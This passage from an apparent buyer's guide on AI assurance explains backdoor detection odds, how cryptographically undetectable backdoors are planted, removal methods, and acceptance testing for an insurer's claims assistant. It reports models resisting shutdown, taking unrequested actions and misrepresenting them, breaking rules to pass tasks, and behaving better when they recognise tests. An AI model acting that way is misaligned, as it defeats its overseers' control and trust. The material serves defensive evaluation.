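With n = 10,000, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The supplier can therefore be 95% confident that the assistant fails on fewer than 0.03% of such claims. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests approximates this limit.

For an insurer that handles 200,000 claims a year, a rate of 0.03% would still mean 60 bad summaries. The greater problem is that the calculation applies only if future claims resemble those in the test. If the supplier's dishonest employee chose a reference number that appears in none of the 10,000 files, the assistant could fail on every claim that contains it, and the employee can add the number to a file whenever he likes. A million clean results would lower the limit to 0.0003% but would not rule out this failure.

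### How much a scan result changes the odds

A scanner searches for triggers instead of waiting for one to turn up, but its result also needs interpreting. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real share. Among a million models, the scanner would give these results:

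| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 backdoored models | 900 | 100 |
| 999,000 clean models | 49,950 | 949,050 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 alarms are correct, or about 1.8%. An alarm is a reason to investigate, but if a buyer rejected every flagged model, nearly all the rejected models would be clean. After a clean result, the chance of a backdoor falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. The scan does reduce the risk, but most of the reassurance comes from the assumption that backdoors are rare.

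A scanner can look much better in a test than in use, because researchers need plenty of backdoored models to test it on. In early rounds of TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2019, about half of the models were backdoored. This is a sensible way to compare detectors, but about 95% of the invented scanner's alarms would be correct in such a round, compared with 1.8% in the table.

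The 90% detection rate is also doubtful, because it holds only for the kinds of backdoor in the scanner's test set. If the scanner caught 10% of the kind the attacker used, a clean result would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 1,055.

Hughes and colleagues tried to make backdoors harder to notice by training models to respond to the trigger while keeping their internal activity and outputs on clean inputs close to those of the original model. For backdoors that made replies negative, this worked in most of the smaller models, with an average attack success rate of about 68%. For backdoors that switched off refusals, the average was only about 9%, compared with 39% under ordinary training. The largest models tested, with 8 billion parameters, lost roughly half of their general ability. The researchers did not measure whether a detector would miss the backdoors.

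### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Even if scanners improve, there is a mathematical limit to what they can detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. A test is efficient if its running time stays manageable as the model grows.

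The paper's example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can make a tiny change to any application, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan. The theorem has two versions, depending on what the bank can inspect.

In the black-box version, the bank can only send inputs and read outputs. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. These are called one-way functions, and digital signatures rely on the same assumption. The attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of each application as a message and another as a possible signature. Ordinary applications contain no valid signature, so the classifier gives its normal answer. When the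 attacker signs an application with the secret key, the checker overrides that answer.

Without the key, the bank cannot find a single input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even if it reads the weights. An expert who read them might notice the checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. Seeing some of the attacker's signed applications would not help the bank make a new one.

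The white-box version is stronger, because the bank has the weights and the training data and still cannot tell whether there is a backdoor. However, Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for a few simple kinds of model. One of them gives its yes-or-no answer according to the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where x is the input. The training algorithm picks the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the wᵢ. The attacker runs this algorithm correctly on the right data, but takes the random numbers from a rigged source. Adding the secret key to x then shifts every angle by about half a turn. Each cosine changes sign, so the total does too, and the answer is reversed.

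The rigged numbers look random to anyone without the key. Telling them apart from untampered ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are too hard to solve in practice. In this version, however, anyone who compares one altered input with its original can work out the key and reuse it.

### Why practical scanners can still work

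The theorem shows that some backdoors are undetectable, but not that any particular backdoor is undetectable. It rules out an efficient scanner that catches every possible backdoor, so a supplier that claims to have one is mistaken or dishonest. The theorem doesn't contradict the good results of Microsoft's scanner, because nobody designed the backdoors in that test to meet the theorem's conditions.

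The white-box proof covers networks with a single hidden layer, whose random weights stay fixed during training. A large language model has dozens of layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They also suggest that backdoors planted by poisoning the training data would probably be detectable.

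Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a mathematical argument for a related limit on poisoning. The argument concerns triggers that are rules, such as a style of writing, rather than one fixed phrase. A poisoned model has to learn the rule from labelled examples. If training can teach it the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant the backdoor by poisoning.

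Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one case, the trigger depended on whether the number in a single secret position was large. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models recognised the trigger with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's with 85–93%. In the other case, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, and both sides scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised much of their training data without learning the rule.

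This result helps an investigator more than a buyer, because recovering the trigger rule requires examples with and without the trigger, and the insurer has none before something goes wrong. Kaneko also tried to get the examples by running an existing trigger-inversion tool on the backdoored model. This worked when the trigger was a combination of a few strings, but mostly failed when it was a combination of ten. His proof concerns recovering the trigger rule, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor.

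The argument doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. This is another reason for the insurer to ask who can change the stored weights.

### Backdoors that use ordinary circuits

Scanning for unusual internal activity assumes that a backdoor has its own mechanism. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found that this assumption may be wrong for backdoors planted during pretraining. They studied Gaperon, a family of models in which the developers planted a harmless backdoor. Three Latin words make the models switch from English to French or German.

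The researchers tested which attention heads (the units that carry information from one token to another) cause the switch. They gave a model a fake trigger, replaced one head's activity with its average under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely a French or German continuation became. They repeated this with ordinary French and German text in place of the trigger, then compared the ten most important heads in each case.

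Depending on the model and language, three to six of the ten heads were the same. Chance would produce almost no overlap. The trigger therefore seems to work partly by switching on the heads that the model already uses to write in French or German. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that detection methods based on unusual activity can miss this kind of trigger.

The evidence is limited to one harmless behaviour in one family of models. Disabling the shared heads in the two larger models affected German but not French, possibly because these models write French so readily. The researchers leave open whether harmful backdoors also use existing circuits. If the insurer's assistant had learned to omit signs of fraud, it might do so using the parts of the network it normally uses to leave out unimportant details, and a scanner would be unlikely to flag them.

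### Cleaning a model without finding the backdoor

If a scan can't prove that a model is clean, a buyer might skip detection and treat every model as if it had a backdoor. The supplier could then fine-tune the model again, remove some of its weights (pruning), or train it to ignore a trigger (unlearning). All three methods require access to the weights, so a buyer with only API access could not use them.

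In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on Llama 3.1 8B, which they had trained to comply with harmful requests when a prompt had one of three triggers: a random string, Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. The table gives the attack success rate for each trigger. Ability is a score from 0 to 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness. Its range covers the three backdoored models.

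| Treatment | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% | 5.3–5.4 |
| Pruning half of the weights added in fine-tuning | 75% | 92% | 71% | 5.0–5.5 |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 83% | 88% | 69% | 4.8–5.1 |
| CROW, which makes activity more consistent inside the model | 76% | 91% | 77% | 4.9–5.3 |
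| BEEAR, which counters the shift in activity that triggers cause | 8% | 59% | 16% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% | 5.2–5.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning and pruning left most of the backdoors working. The sleeper agents experiment had already shown that safety training can also fail to remove a backdoor. BEEAR nearly eliminated the random-string backdoor but also ruined the model.

Fine-tuning works much better on some models than on others. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, which tested four kinds of attack on five models, reports an average attack success rate of 65% before treatment and 23% after fine-tuning on safety data. The rate after fine-tuning was 1% for Qwen2.5 7B but 54% for Llama 2 7B. A supplier that saw fine-tuning work on one model could easily overestimate its effect on another.

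An attacker could also block fine-tuning altogether. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A supplier would probably notice, because the model would not learn from the sample claims either.

### Pruning at random and pruning a target

Pruning would be an attractive solution if a backdoor occupied a small part of the network and general ability were spread throughout it. Hughes and colleagues tested this on their ToxScreen models, measuring general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The unpruned models scored about 58%.

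For backdoors that switched off refusals, the average attack success rate before pruning was about 21%. Removing half the attention heads lowered it to about 10%, and removing half the multilayer perceptron layers (the other main component of a transformer) lowered it to about 7%. MMLU scores fell to 43–45%, roughly three-quarters of their original level. Removing half the individual weights across the whole model reduced attack success to about 2%, but MMLU fell to 30%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

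The method failed for backdoors that made replies negative. Pruning half of the heads or layers reduced attack success from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of general ability. At 90% pruning, MMLU accuracy dropped to chance while attack success rose to between 61% and 81%. A model that damaged may write text too garbled for the attack figure to mean much, but the figure isn't evidence that the backdoor was removed. The insurer is concerned about slanted or incomplete summaries, which are closer to the effects of this kind of backdoor than to those of the kind that disables refusals.

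Targeted pruning does far less damage. The neuron-pruning study searches for short strings that make the model comply with harmful requests, then compares each neuron's activity with and without those strings and weakens the neurons that react most strongly. Weakening about 0.1% of the neurons cut the average attack success rate from 65% to 3%, and the models kept around 97% of their ability on average. On a model with 70 billion parameters, the rate fell from 57% to 7%.

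The strings that the search found were mostly gibberish and did not much resemble the planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues would probably classify many of them as general jailbreaks. Still, weakening the neurons that responded to these strings also disabled the original triggers, so a supplier may not need to recover the real trigger to remove its effect. However, the researchers kept only strings that worked at least 90% as well as the original trigger, a threshold that a supplier could not set for an unknown backdoor. The search also starts from harmful requests that the model ought to refuse, and nobody has shown that it would find a backdoor that makes the model favour a repair firm.

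### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

The most successful method in the table begins by adding another backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues trained the already compromised model to comply with harmful requests that contained a word they had chosen. They then trained it to refuse such requests even when the word was present. This also disabled the original backdoor, even though neither step used its trigger. Each step needed only about 200 examples of the chosen trigger.

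The method seems to work because different triggers with the same purpose change a model's internal activity in similar ways. It also worked on Qwen and Mistral models, though the Mistral models lost around a tenth of their ability score when the researchers treated them after delivery. The main limitation is that the defender has to know what the original backdoor does. A dummy backdoor that inserted an insult did not reliably remove one that disabled refusals. The researchers did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it and planned for it.

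Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that unlearning sometimes carries over between backdoors with different purposes. They planted eight backdoors in each of several models, all triggered by three unusual words. The backdoors changed the language, mood or capitalisation of the text, or made the model write a fixed sentence. The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model to continue normally after that backdoor's trigger.

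In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that made the model switch to German, or either of the two that changed its capitalisation, also disabled the one that made it switch to French. Training on clean text alone removed none of the eight backdoors. The insurer's supplier might therefore fail to remove a developer's backdoor by fine-tuning on honest claims, even a large number of them.

The backdoors that wrote a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", almost always survived the removal of other kinds. Microsoft's scanner detects this type best, so the two approaches might complement each other. But all eight triggers had the same form, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore any three odd words. Their result does not show that unlearning would remove a backdoor triggered by an ordinary name or topic.

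### What cleaning would mean for the insurer

All the researchers knew the trigger, so they could measure the attack success rate before and after treatment. The insurer's supplier would not know the trigger, so it could measure how much ability the model lost but not whether the treatment had worked. It might accept a worse product to remove a backdoor that was never there. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, routine treatment would be unnecessary for the other 999.

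An inexpensive treatment may still be worthwhile if the supplier has a specific worry. For example, to guard against the assistant omitting signs of fraud, the supplier could train it to omit them when a chosen word appears, then train it to include them despite the word. Nobody seems to have tested the method on this behaviour, so the supplier should describe it as an additional precaution, not as proof that a backdoor has been removed. The supplier would also need to keep the intermediate version out of the product, because that version contains the backdoor it planted.

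If the supplier has good evidence that its base model is compromised, it would do better to start again from another developer's model. It would have to repeat the fine-tuning, but it would no longer depend on a removal method whose success it can't measure. If an employee may have poisoned the sample claims, changing the base model won't help, and the supplier has to rebuild the training set from the original files. Either way, the supplier has to repeat its tests on the new model.

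## Validation before deployment

Validation means testing, before deployment, whether a model is fit for a stated use. The insurer first has to write that use down. For its assistant, the use might be to summarise English-language motor and home claims of up to 80 pages, for trained handlers who open the original file before refusing a claim. Each detail affects the test. If handlers refused claims based on the summary alone, a customer could lose a payout because the summary left out a fact, so the insurer would need a much lower error rate.

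A supplier may offer other test results instead, such as a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that many models attempt, so their scores can be compared. DualChem, which Scale AI built with the US government's AI testing centre, contains 600 chemistry questions. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the top models answered roughly 67% of them correctly. Scores like these help rank models on chemistry, but a model that ranks last could still work well as a claims assistant.

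In red-teaming, people or programs attack a model to make it fail. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary work, because red-teamers choose unusual inputs.

Backdoor detection, for example with a weight scanner, looks for planted behaviour regardless of the model's job. Even a perfect scan would not show whether a claims assistant confuses the claimant with the other driver. A backdoored assistant can also pass ordinary tests. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Its report is a political document, but experiments with backdoored models support this warning.

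### Why a base model's test results don't carry over

The developer of the insurer's base model may well have published safety tests, but those tests were run before the supplier trained the model further. Further training can make a model less safe even when the training data is harmless. Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, and then sent them harmful requests. The share of requests that received a fully harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama 2 7B.

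Later work found the same effect with narrower training data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on school maths problems, sentiment labelling or code. Adding harmful examples to the data made the problem worse. These models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the insurer's base model may be less affected, but the supplier can only find out by testing it.

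Researchers have several explanations for why fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply and a small part of the weights, which would make it easy to overwrite. It also points out that a filter for toxic text will not remove the training examples responsible, because nothing in them is toxic. The format of the examples may matter more than their subject. An earlier study cited in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that lists, bullet points and mathematical formats tended to do the most damage, and the supplier's sample summaries probably contain many bullet points.

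An attacker could weaken a model's safeguards with training data that looks harmless. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers did this by training a model on harmless examples that it represented internally in a similar way to harmful ones. A supplier that read every example in such a set would find nothing wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards.

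Further training can change a model's abilities as well as its refusals. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, says in its description of *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from later training. GLM-5.3's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws more than doubled, and Z.ai says this ability grew faster than the company expected.

Changing a model's instructions can also have a large effect. In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety group, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by warning it that a program was about to shut it down. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled the program in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The weights were presumably the same. A safety result therefore applies to the combination of model and system prompt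 that was tested, and the insurer's supplier has probably changed both.

Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that merging and compression raise similar doubts. Merging usually averages the weights of several models, so one model with weak safeguards can weaken those of the merged model. Compression is harder to judge because the usual check measures ability. If a compressed model matches the original's score on science questions, its owner may wrongly assume that its safeguards have survived too. The supplier needs to repeat the safety tests on the compressed file.

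### Official evaluations of open-weight models

A buyer can sometimes find a government evaluation of the base model. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has produced these evaluations. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of how to test a third-party model.

CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so it knew which file it was testing. It used a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to customers. Before running its own tests, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published results, on science and maths questions. Mismatched scores would have indicated a setup error or damage from compression. Leaving out a short prompt that Z.ai recommends for maths lowered scores on the maths tests by 5–10%.

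CAISI also used a private benchmark, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language and hidden tests check the result. The table combines CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 with those it published two months earlier for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (CAISI, 2026).

| Test | Questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 91% | 90% | 91% |
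| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | Public | 79% | 74% | 75% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Private | 60% | 44% | 42% |

The two open-weight models come close to Opus 4.6 on the public tests but trail it by 16 to 18 points on the private one. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between two versions of Opus that are later and stronger than 4.6. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old, but by CAISI's it was about eight months behind. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance, so it could not have selected the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

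This is a good reason to distrust scores on tests that everyone can see, although it does not prove that either developer trained its model on the public questions, because PortBench also requires a different skill. Scale AI's head of policy told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test better than the skill. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST has since set up a service that grades models on data nobody else has. The drawback of a private test is that outsiders can't check the questions.

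To combine scores from many tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the values that best fit all the results and converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point advantage means ten times the odds of success. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. On a question that Opus answers correctly half the time, DeepSeek's odds would be about a third as high, or a 24% chance of success.

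A single score is convenient but hides how much a model's performance varies between tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on one set of competition maths problems (97% to 92%) but lost to it on abstract puzzles (46% to 63%). Neither result would help the insurer predict how well a model summarises claims.

The safety results for GLM-5.2 also depend on how the model is used. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI added a known jailbreak. But when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step, it never refused. A buyer who saw only the first result would overestimate its safeguards.

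CAISI also tested hidden instructions like the one the insurer's claimant puts in a repair invoice. It planted hostile instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, using the best of 31 publicly known attacks for each case, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. An automated search for new attacks succeeded more often, though GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more attempts than other open-weight models and fewer than the closed American ones. In CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, in 2025, similar attacks got DeepSeek R1 to try to send out login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. A buyer who judged all Chinese models by the 2025 figures would underestimate GLM-5.2's resistance to these attacks.

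These evaluations have several limitations. CAISI ran the safety tests on American models with their developers' filters switched on, and on open-weight models without any. That matches how a company would first receive each model, but it compares a complete product with a model that has no added safeguards. Neither condition matches the insurer's assistant, because its supplier has retrained the model and added filters. Some evaluations are also narrow, such as the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only hacking.

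Critics also question CAISI's independence. Its 2025 announcement, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, lists low adoption among DeepSeek's shortcomings, although adoption is not an obvious concern for a safety tester. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and, according to two former officials, now reported informally to a White House office. The published figures are still useful because CAISI described its methods in detail, but the insurer can't count on finding an official evaluation of a newer model.

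### Audits by another model

A tester who can only send text to a model can cover far more situations by using a second model to write the messages. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, works this way. The tester writes a short description of a situation, called a seed. An auditor model plays the user and simulates the output of any tools the tested model calls. A judge model then reads the conversation and scores it for behaviour such as deceiving the user.

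Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes 181 seeds. For each tested model, Anthropic ran every seed with two different auditors, and three judges scored each of the 362 conversations. Anthropic found that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes took actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them when questioned. A benchmark that checks only final answers would probably miss this behavior.

The scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Anthropic acknowledges that their absolute size depends on how many seeds could provoke the behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. A deception score of 0.02 therefore doesn't mean that a model will deceive 2% of its users. Anthropic also used its own models as auditor and judge when testing competitors' models, although it used models from OpenAI and Google as well. In May 2026 it handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic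 hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

The insurer would need its own seeds. In one, a claims manager might hint that he would prefer the summary to leave out an earlier water leak. The auditor could try dozens of versions of this, with different managers and claims, and the judge would check whether the summary still mentioned the leak.

### The 2025 auditing game

Objectives that a model conceals are harder to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find one. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward model, the program that scores replies during training. The flaws were fictional preferences, such as one for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to satisfy these preferences even when users would not want it to, and to avoid admitting that it did so.

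Four teams that knew nothing about the objective then had three days to investigate the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective. The fourth had only API access to the model and no training data, and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, using deceptive prompts to extract information from the model, and examining its internal activity with sparse autoencoders.

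This is only one game with four teams, and the fourth lacked both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The training data was also unusually revealing because it included documents that described the flaws. Marks and colleagues found that the model's text output alone could sometimes expose the secret. The model had learned not to reveal the flaws when writing as the assistant, but it would describe them when made to write the user's side of the conversation. Making it do this requires control of the chat format, which many APIs don't offer.

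The insurer is in the same position as the fourth team. Its supplier is better placed because it has the weights and its own fine-tuning data, but it lacks the base model's training data. An audit by the supplier would therefore be more likely to find an objective introduced during fine-tuning than one the developer put in the base model.

### Models that recognise a test

Any behavioural test can mislead if the model detects the test and behaves better than usual. Fangcun AI cautioned that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash often appeared to recognise its evaluations, so the results may not fully reflect its behaviour in normal use.

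Some simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the tests and never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves at a rate f when it doesn't recognise a test, the tester will observe a rate of

f × (1 − r)

If the tester observes a rate of 1% and the model recognised 80% of the tests, the true rate in ordinary use is 5%. If the model recognised all of the tests, the observed rate would be zero regardless of the true rate.

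Nobody can measure r directly. Testers usually count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test, but a model could recognize a test without mentioning it. To lower this count in Petri, Anthropic rewrote the seeds to include realistic names, places and background, and added a program that checks each message from the auditor and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. On Claude models, the new seeds reduced the count by a median of 21.7%, the checking program by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so the combined 47.3% would take a model that mentioned a possible test in 40% of conversations down to about 21%. Anthropic expects unspoken recognition to fall too but has no firm evidence of how much.

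To make the tests more realistic, Anthropic had made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models overlooked them. A lower rate of bad behaviour in the new tests could therefore mean that a model had missed the opportunities.

The insurer can make its tests resemble real use more easily than the safety researchers can, because its stated use is so ordinary. It can test the assistant on real claim files in the same format as live ones, which contain few signs of a test. It could also run the assistant on incoming claims for a month while handlers work without it, then compare the results. Hostile inputs are harder to disguise, but a hidden instruction is less conspicuous in a real repair invoice than in an invented one, so the insurer should base these tests on real files too.

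### An acceptance test for the insurer

An acceptance test is the validation a buyer carries out before agreeing to use a product. In this test, the insurer should run the same tasks on the base model, the fine-tuned model and the deployed system, which includes the system prompt, filters and host. If the fine-tuned model does worse than the base model, the supplier's training is the likely cause. If the deployed system does worse than the fine-tuned model, the cause is probably something added later, such as compression or the system prompt.

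The insurer should set the pass marks before it sees any results, and should define a serious error at the same time. Otherwise someone who wants the project to go ahead can look at the fourth error and decide that it wasn't serious after all. The following figures are invented:

| Part of the test | Number | Pass mark for the deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims, chosen at random | 630 | At most 2 with a serious error |
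| Rare claims, such as subsidence or a claimant with two policies | 150 | At most 3 with a serious error |
| Identical claims with only a name changed | 100 pairs | No difference in the facts reported |
| Real files with a hidden instruction added | 100 | Obeys none |
| Requests it should refuse, such as inventing grounds to reject a claim | 100 | Refuses at least 90 |

The insurer can calculate the first pass mark. If it wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of summaries of ordinary claims contain a serious error, it could test the assistant on 300 claims and allow no serious errors, or on 630 and allow up to two. Either test would pass an assistant with a 1% error rate about 5% of the time, but the larger test is less likely to fail a good assistant. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.2% would pass the smaller test only 55% of the time and the larger one 87% of the time.

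The pass mark for rare claims is looser because 150 files are too few to test a stricter one. Even with three errors in those files, the true error rate could be about 5%, so the insurer might tell handlers to read such files in full. The pairs with changed names check for favouritism towards a repair firm or prejudice against a group of claimants.

Graders should check how the assistant reached its summary, as well as whether the summary is right. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. The model got the correct answers by breaking the rules, and Irregular warned that a test that measured only success could miss this, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The insurer's assistant might copy an adjuster's conclusion instead of drawing on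 the evidence, and its summary would be right only until the adjuster made a mistake. Requiring a page reference for every statement would make such copying easier to spot.

Suppose the three versions then produce these results:

| Version | Ordinary claims with a serious error (of 630) | Requests refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41 | 95 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 81 |
| Deployed system | 2 | 94 |

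The deployed system passes on both counts, but the middle row shows that fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals and that the supplier's filters are compensating. Anyone whose wording got past the filters would reach a model with weaker refusals than the one the developer tested.

To check whether the drop from 95 to 81 could be due to chance, the insurer can look at the requests that only one of the two models refused. Suppose the base model alone refused 16 and the fine-tuned model alone refused two. If fine-tuning had made no difference, either model would have been equally likely to be the one that refused each of those 18 requests, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 760 tests. The insurer could reasonably ask the supplier to retrain the model with examples of refusals. The supplier might use Model Risk Bench, which Infosecurity Magazine reports includes further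 training to reduce risks and tests of whether the training worked.

The supplier would then submit a new version, but repeated attempts make it more likely that an assistant that should fail will pass by luck. An assistant with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the test on ordinary claims. If the supplier could try five times with fresh claims, the chance of passing at least once would be more than 20%. The insurer should limit the number of attempts or make the test larger each time.

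The insurer should also keep part of the test set private, or the supplier could train on the questions, perhaps without meaning to. This is difficult because every claim the insurer sends to the deployed system passes through the host's servers, where the host or the supplier may store it. The insurer can keep the correct answers to itself, but the questions are no longer secret after the first run. It can therefore replace part of the private set after each round and use the contract to forbid training on test inputs.

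Along with the results, the insurer should record exactly what it tested: the hash of the weights, the chat template, the system prompt, the filter settings, the settings that control randomness, the version of the test set and the date. Even careful testers make mistakes in these records. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July 2026 but gives the developer's market value on 17 July, so either somebody revised the report or one of the dates is wrong.

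Any change to a recorded item is a reason to test again. A new system prompt may need only the refusal and hidden-instruction tests and a sample of ordinary claims, while new weights require the full set of tests. Fine-tuning can make safety results less consistent, so the insurer should run the refusal tests several times instead of relying on one score. Monitoring after release can catch unannounced changes, but the insurer still needs to test those that are announced.

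### What only the supplier can test

The insurer can test the deployed system without help. It could also download and test the base model, though it might have to pay a consultant to run it. Only the supplier and the host have the fine-tuned model, so one of them has to test it for the comparison or give the insurer a way to do so.

If the supplier runs the tests, the insurer has to share its questions, so they are no longer private. The insurer could share half of them and keep the other half for testing the deployed system. It would be better for the supplier to open a temporary connection to the fine-tuned model, with the system prompt and filters switched off. The insurer could then run its own questions without having to trust the supplier's scores. An auditor could also use the connection to set the system prompt and invent tools, as Petri's auditor does.

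The supplier must do the remaining work itself. It has to confirm that the hash of the tested weights matches the delivered file, check how compression affected the safeguards, search the fine-tuning data for anything suspicious, and explain any gap between its results and the insurer's. If the supplier's copy makes two serious errors in 630 claims and the deployed system makes 15 on the same files, the insurer should not accept the product until someone has found out why.

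## Model updates: how they are disclosed and how a buyer can detect them

An acceptance test measures how an assistant behaves on one date. To keep relying on the result, the insurer has to learn when the assistant changes, either by being told or by running its own tests. Providers announce some changes months ahead and others not at all, partly because they define "update" more narrowly than a buyer would.

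### What counts as an update

For a buyer, an update is any change on the supplier's side that alters how likely a model is to give each possible reply to the same input under the same settings. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two different summaries of the same claim are not evidence of an update. The definition includes both bug fixes and accidental faults, because it does not depend on the supplier's intent.

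In the clearest case of a model update, the supplier changes the weights but keeps the name. If the supplier fine-tunes the assistant again in May, for example, the insurer has a different model from the one it tested in April.

Editing the system prompt or a filter updates the product, even though the supplier can truthfully say that the model is the same. The effect can be large, as when one added instruction changed how often DeepSeek V4.1 Flash resisted a shutdown. Some replies will also differ if a host replaces the weights with a compressed copy to fit more customers on each processor, though the host may regard this as running the same model at lower cost.

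Rerouting sends a request for one model to a different one. It may affect only a small share of requests, so ten spot checks can all reach the right model even while other requests are being rerouted. Retirement is easier to notice because requests to the retired model usually start to fail. The buyer then has to adopt a replacement, which is also an update.

Moving a model to different processors changes how its arithmetic rounds, which will occasionally change a word in its output. Strictly speaking, the definition counts this as an update, but no provider would announce every instance and few buyers would read the announcements. The insurer could agree to ignore changes that leave test results within their normal variation, but someone would have to run the tests.

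### Aliases and snapshots

Software requests a hosted model by name, which can be a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is tied to one fixed version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* says this lets customers "lock in a specific version of the model". An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different version at any time.

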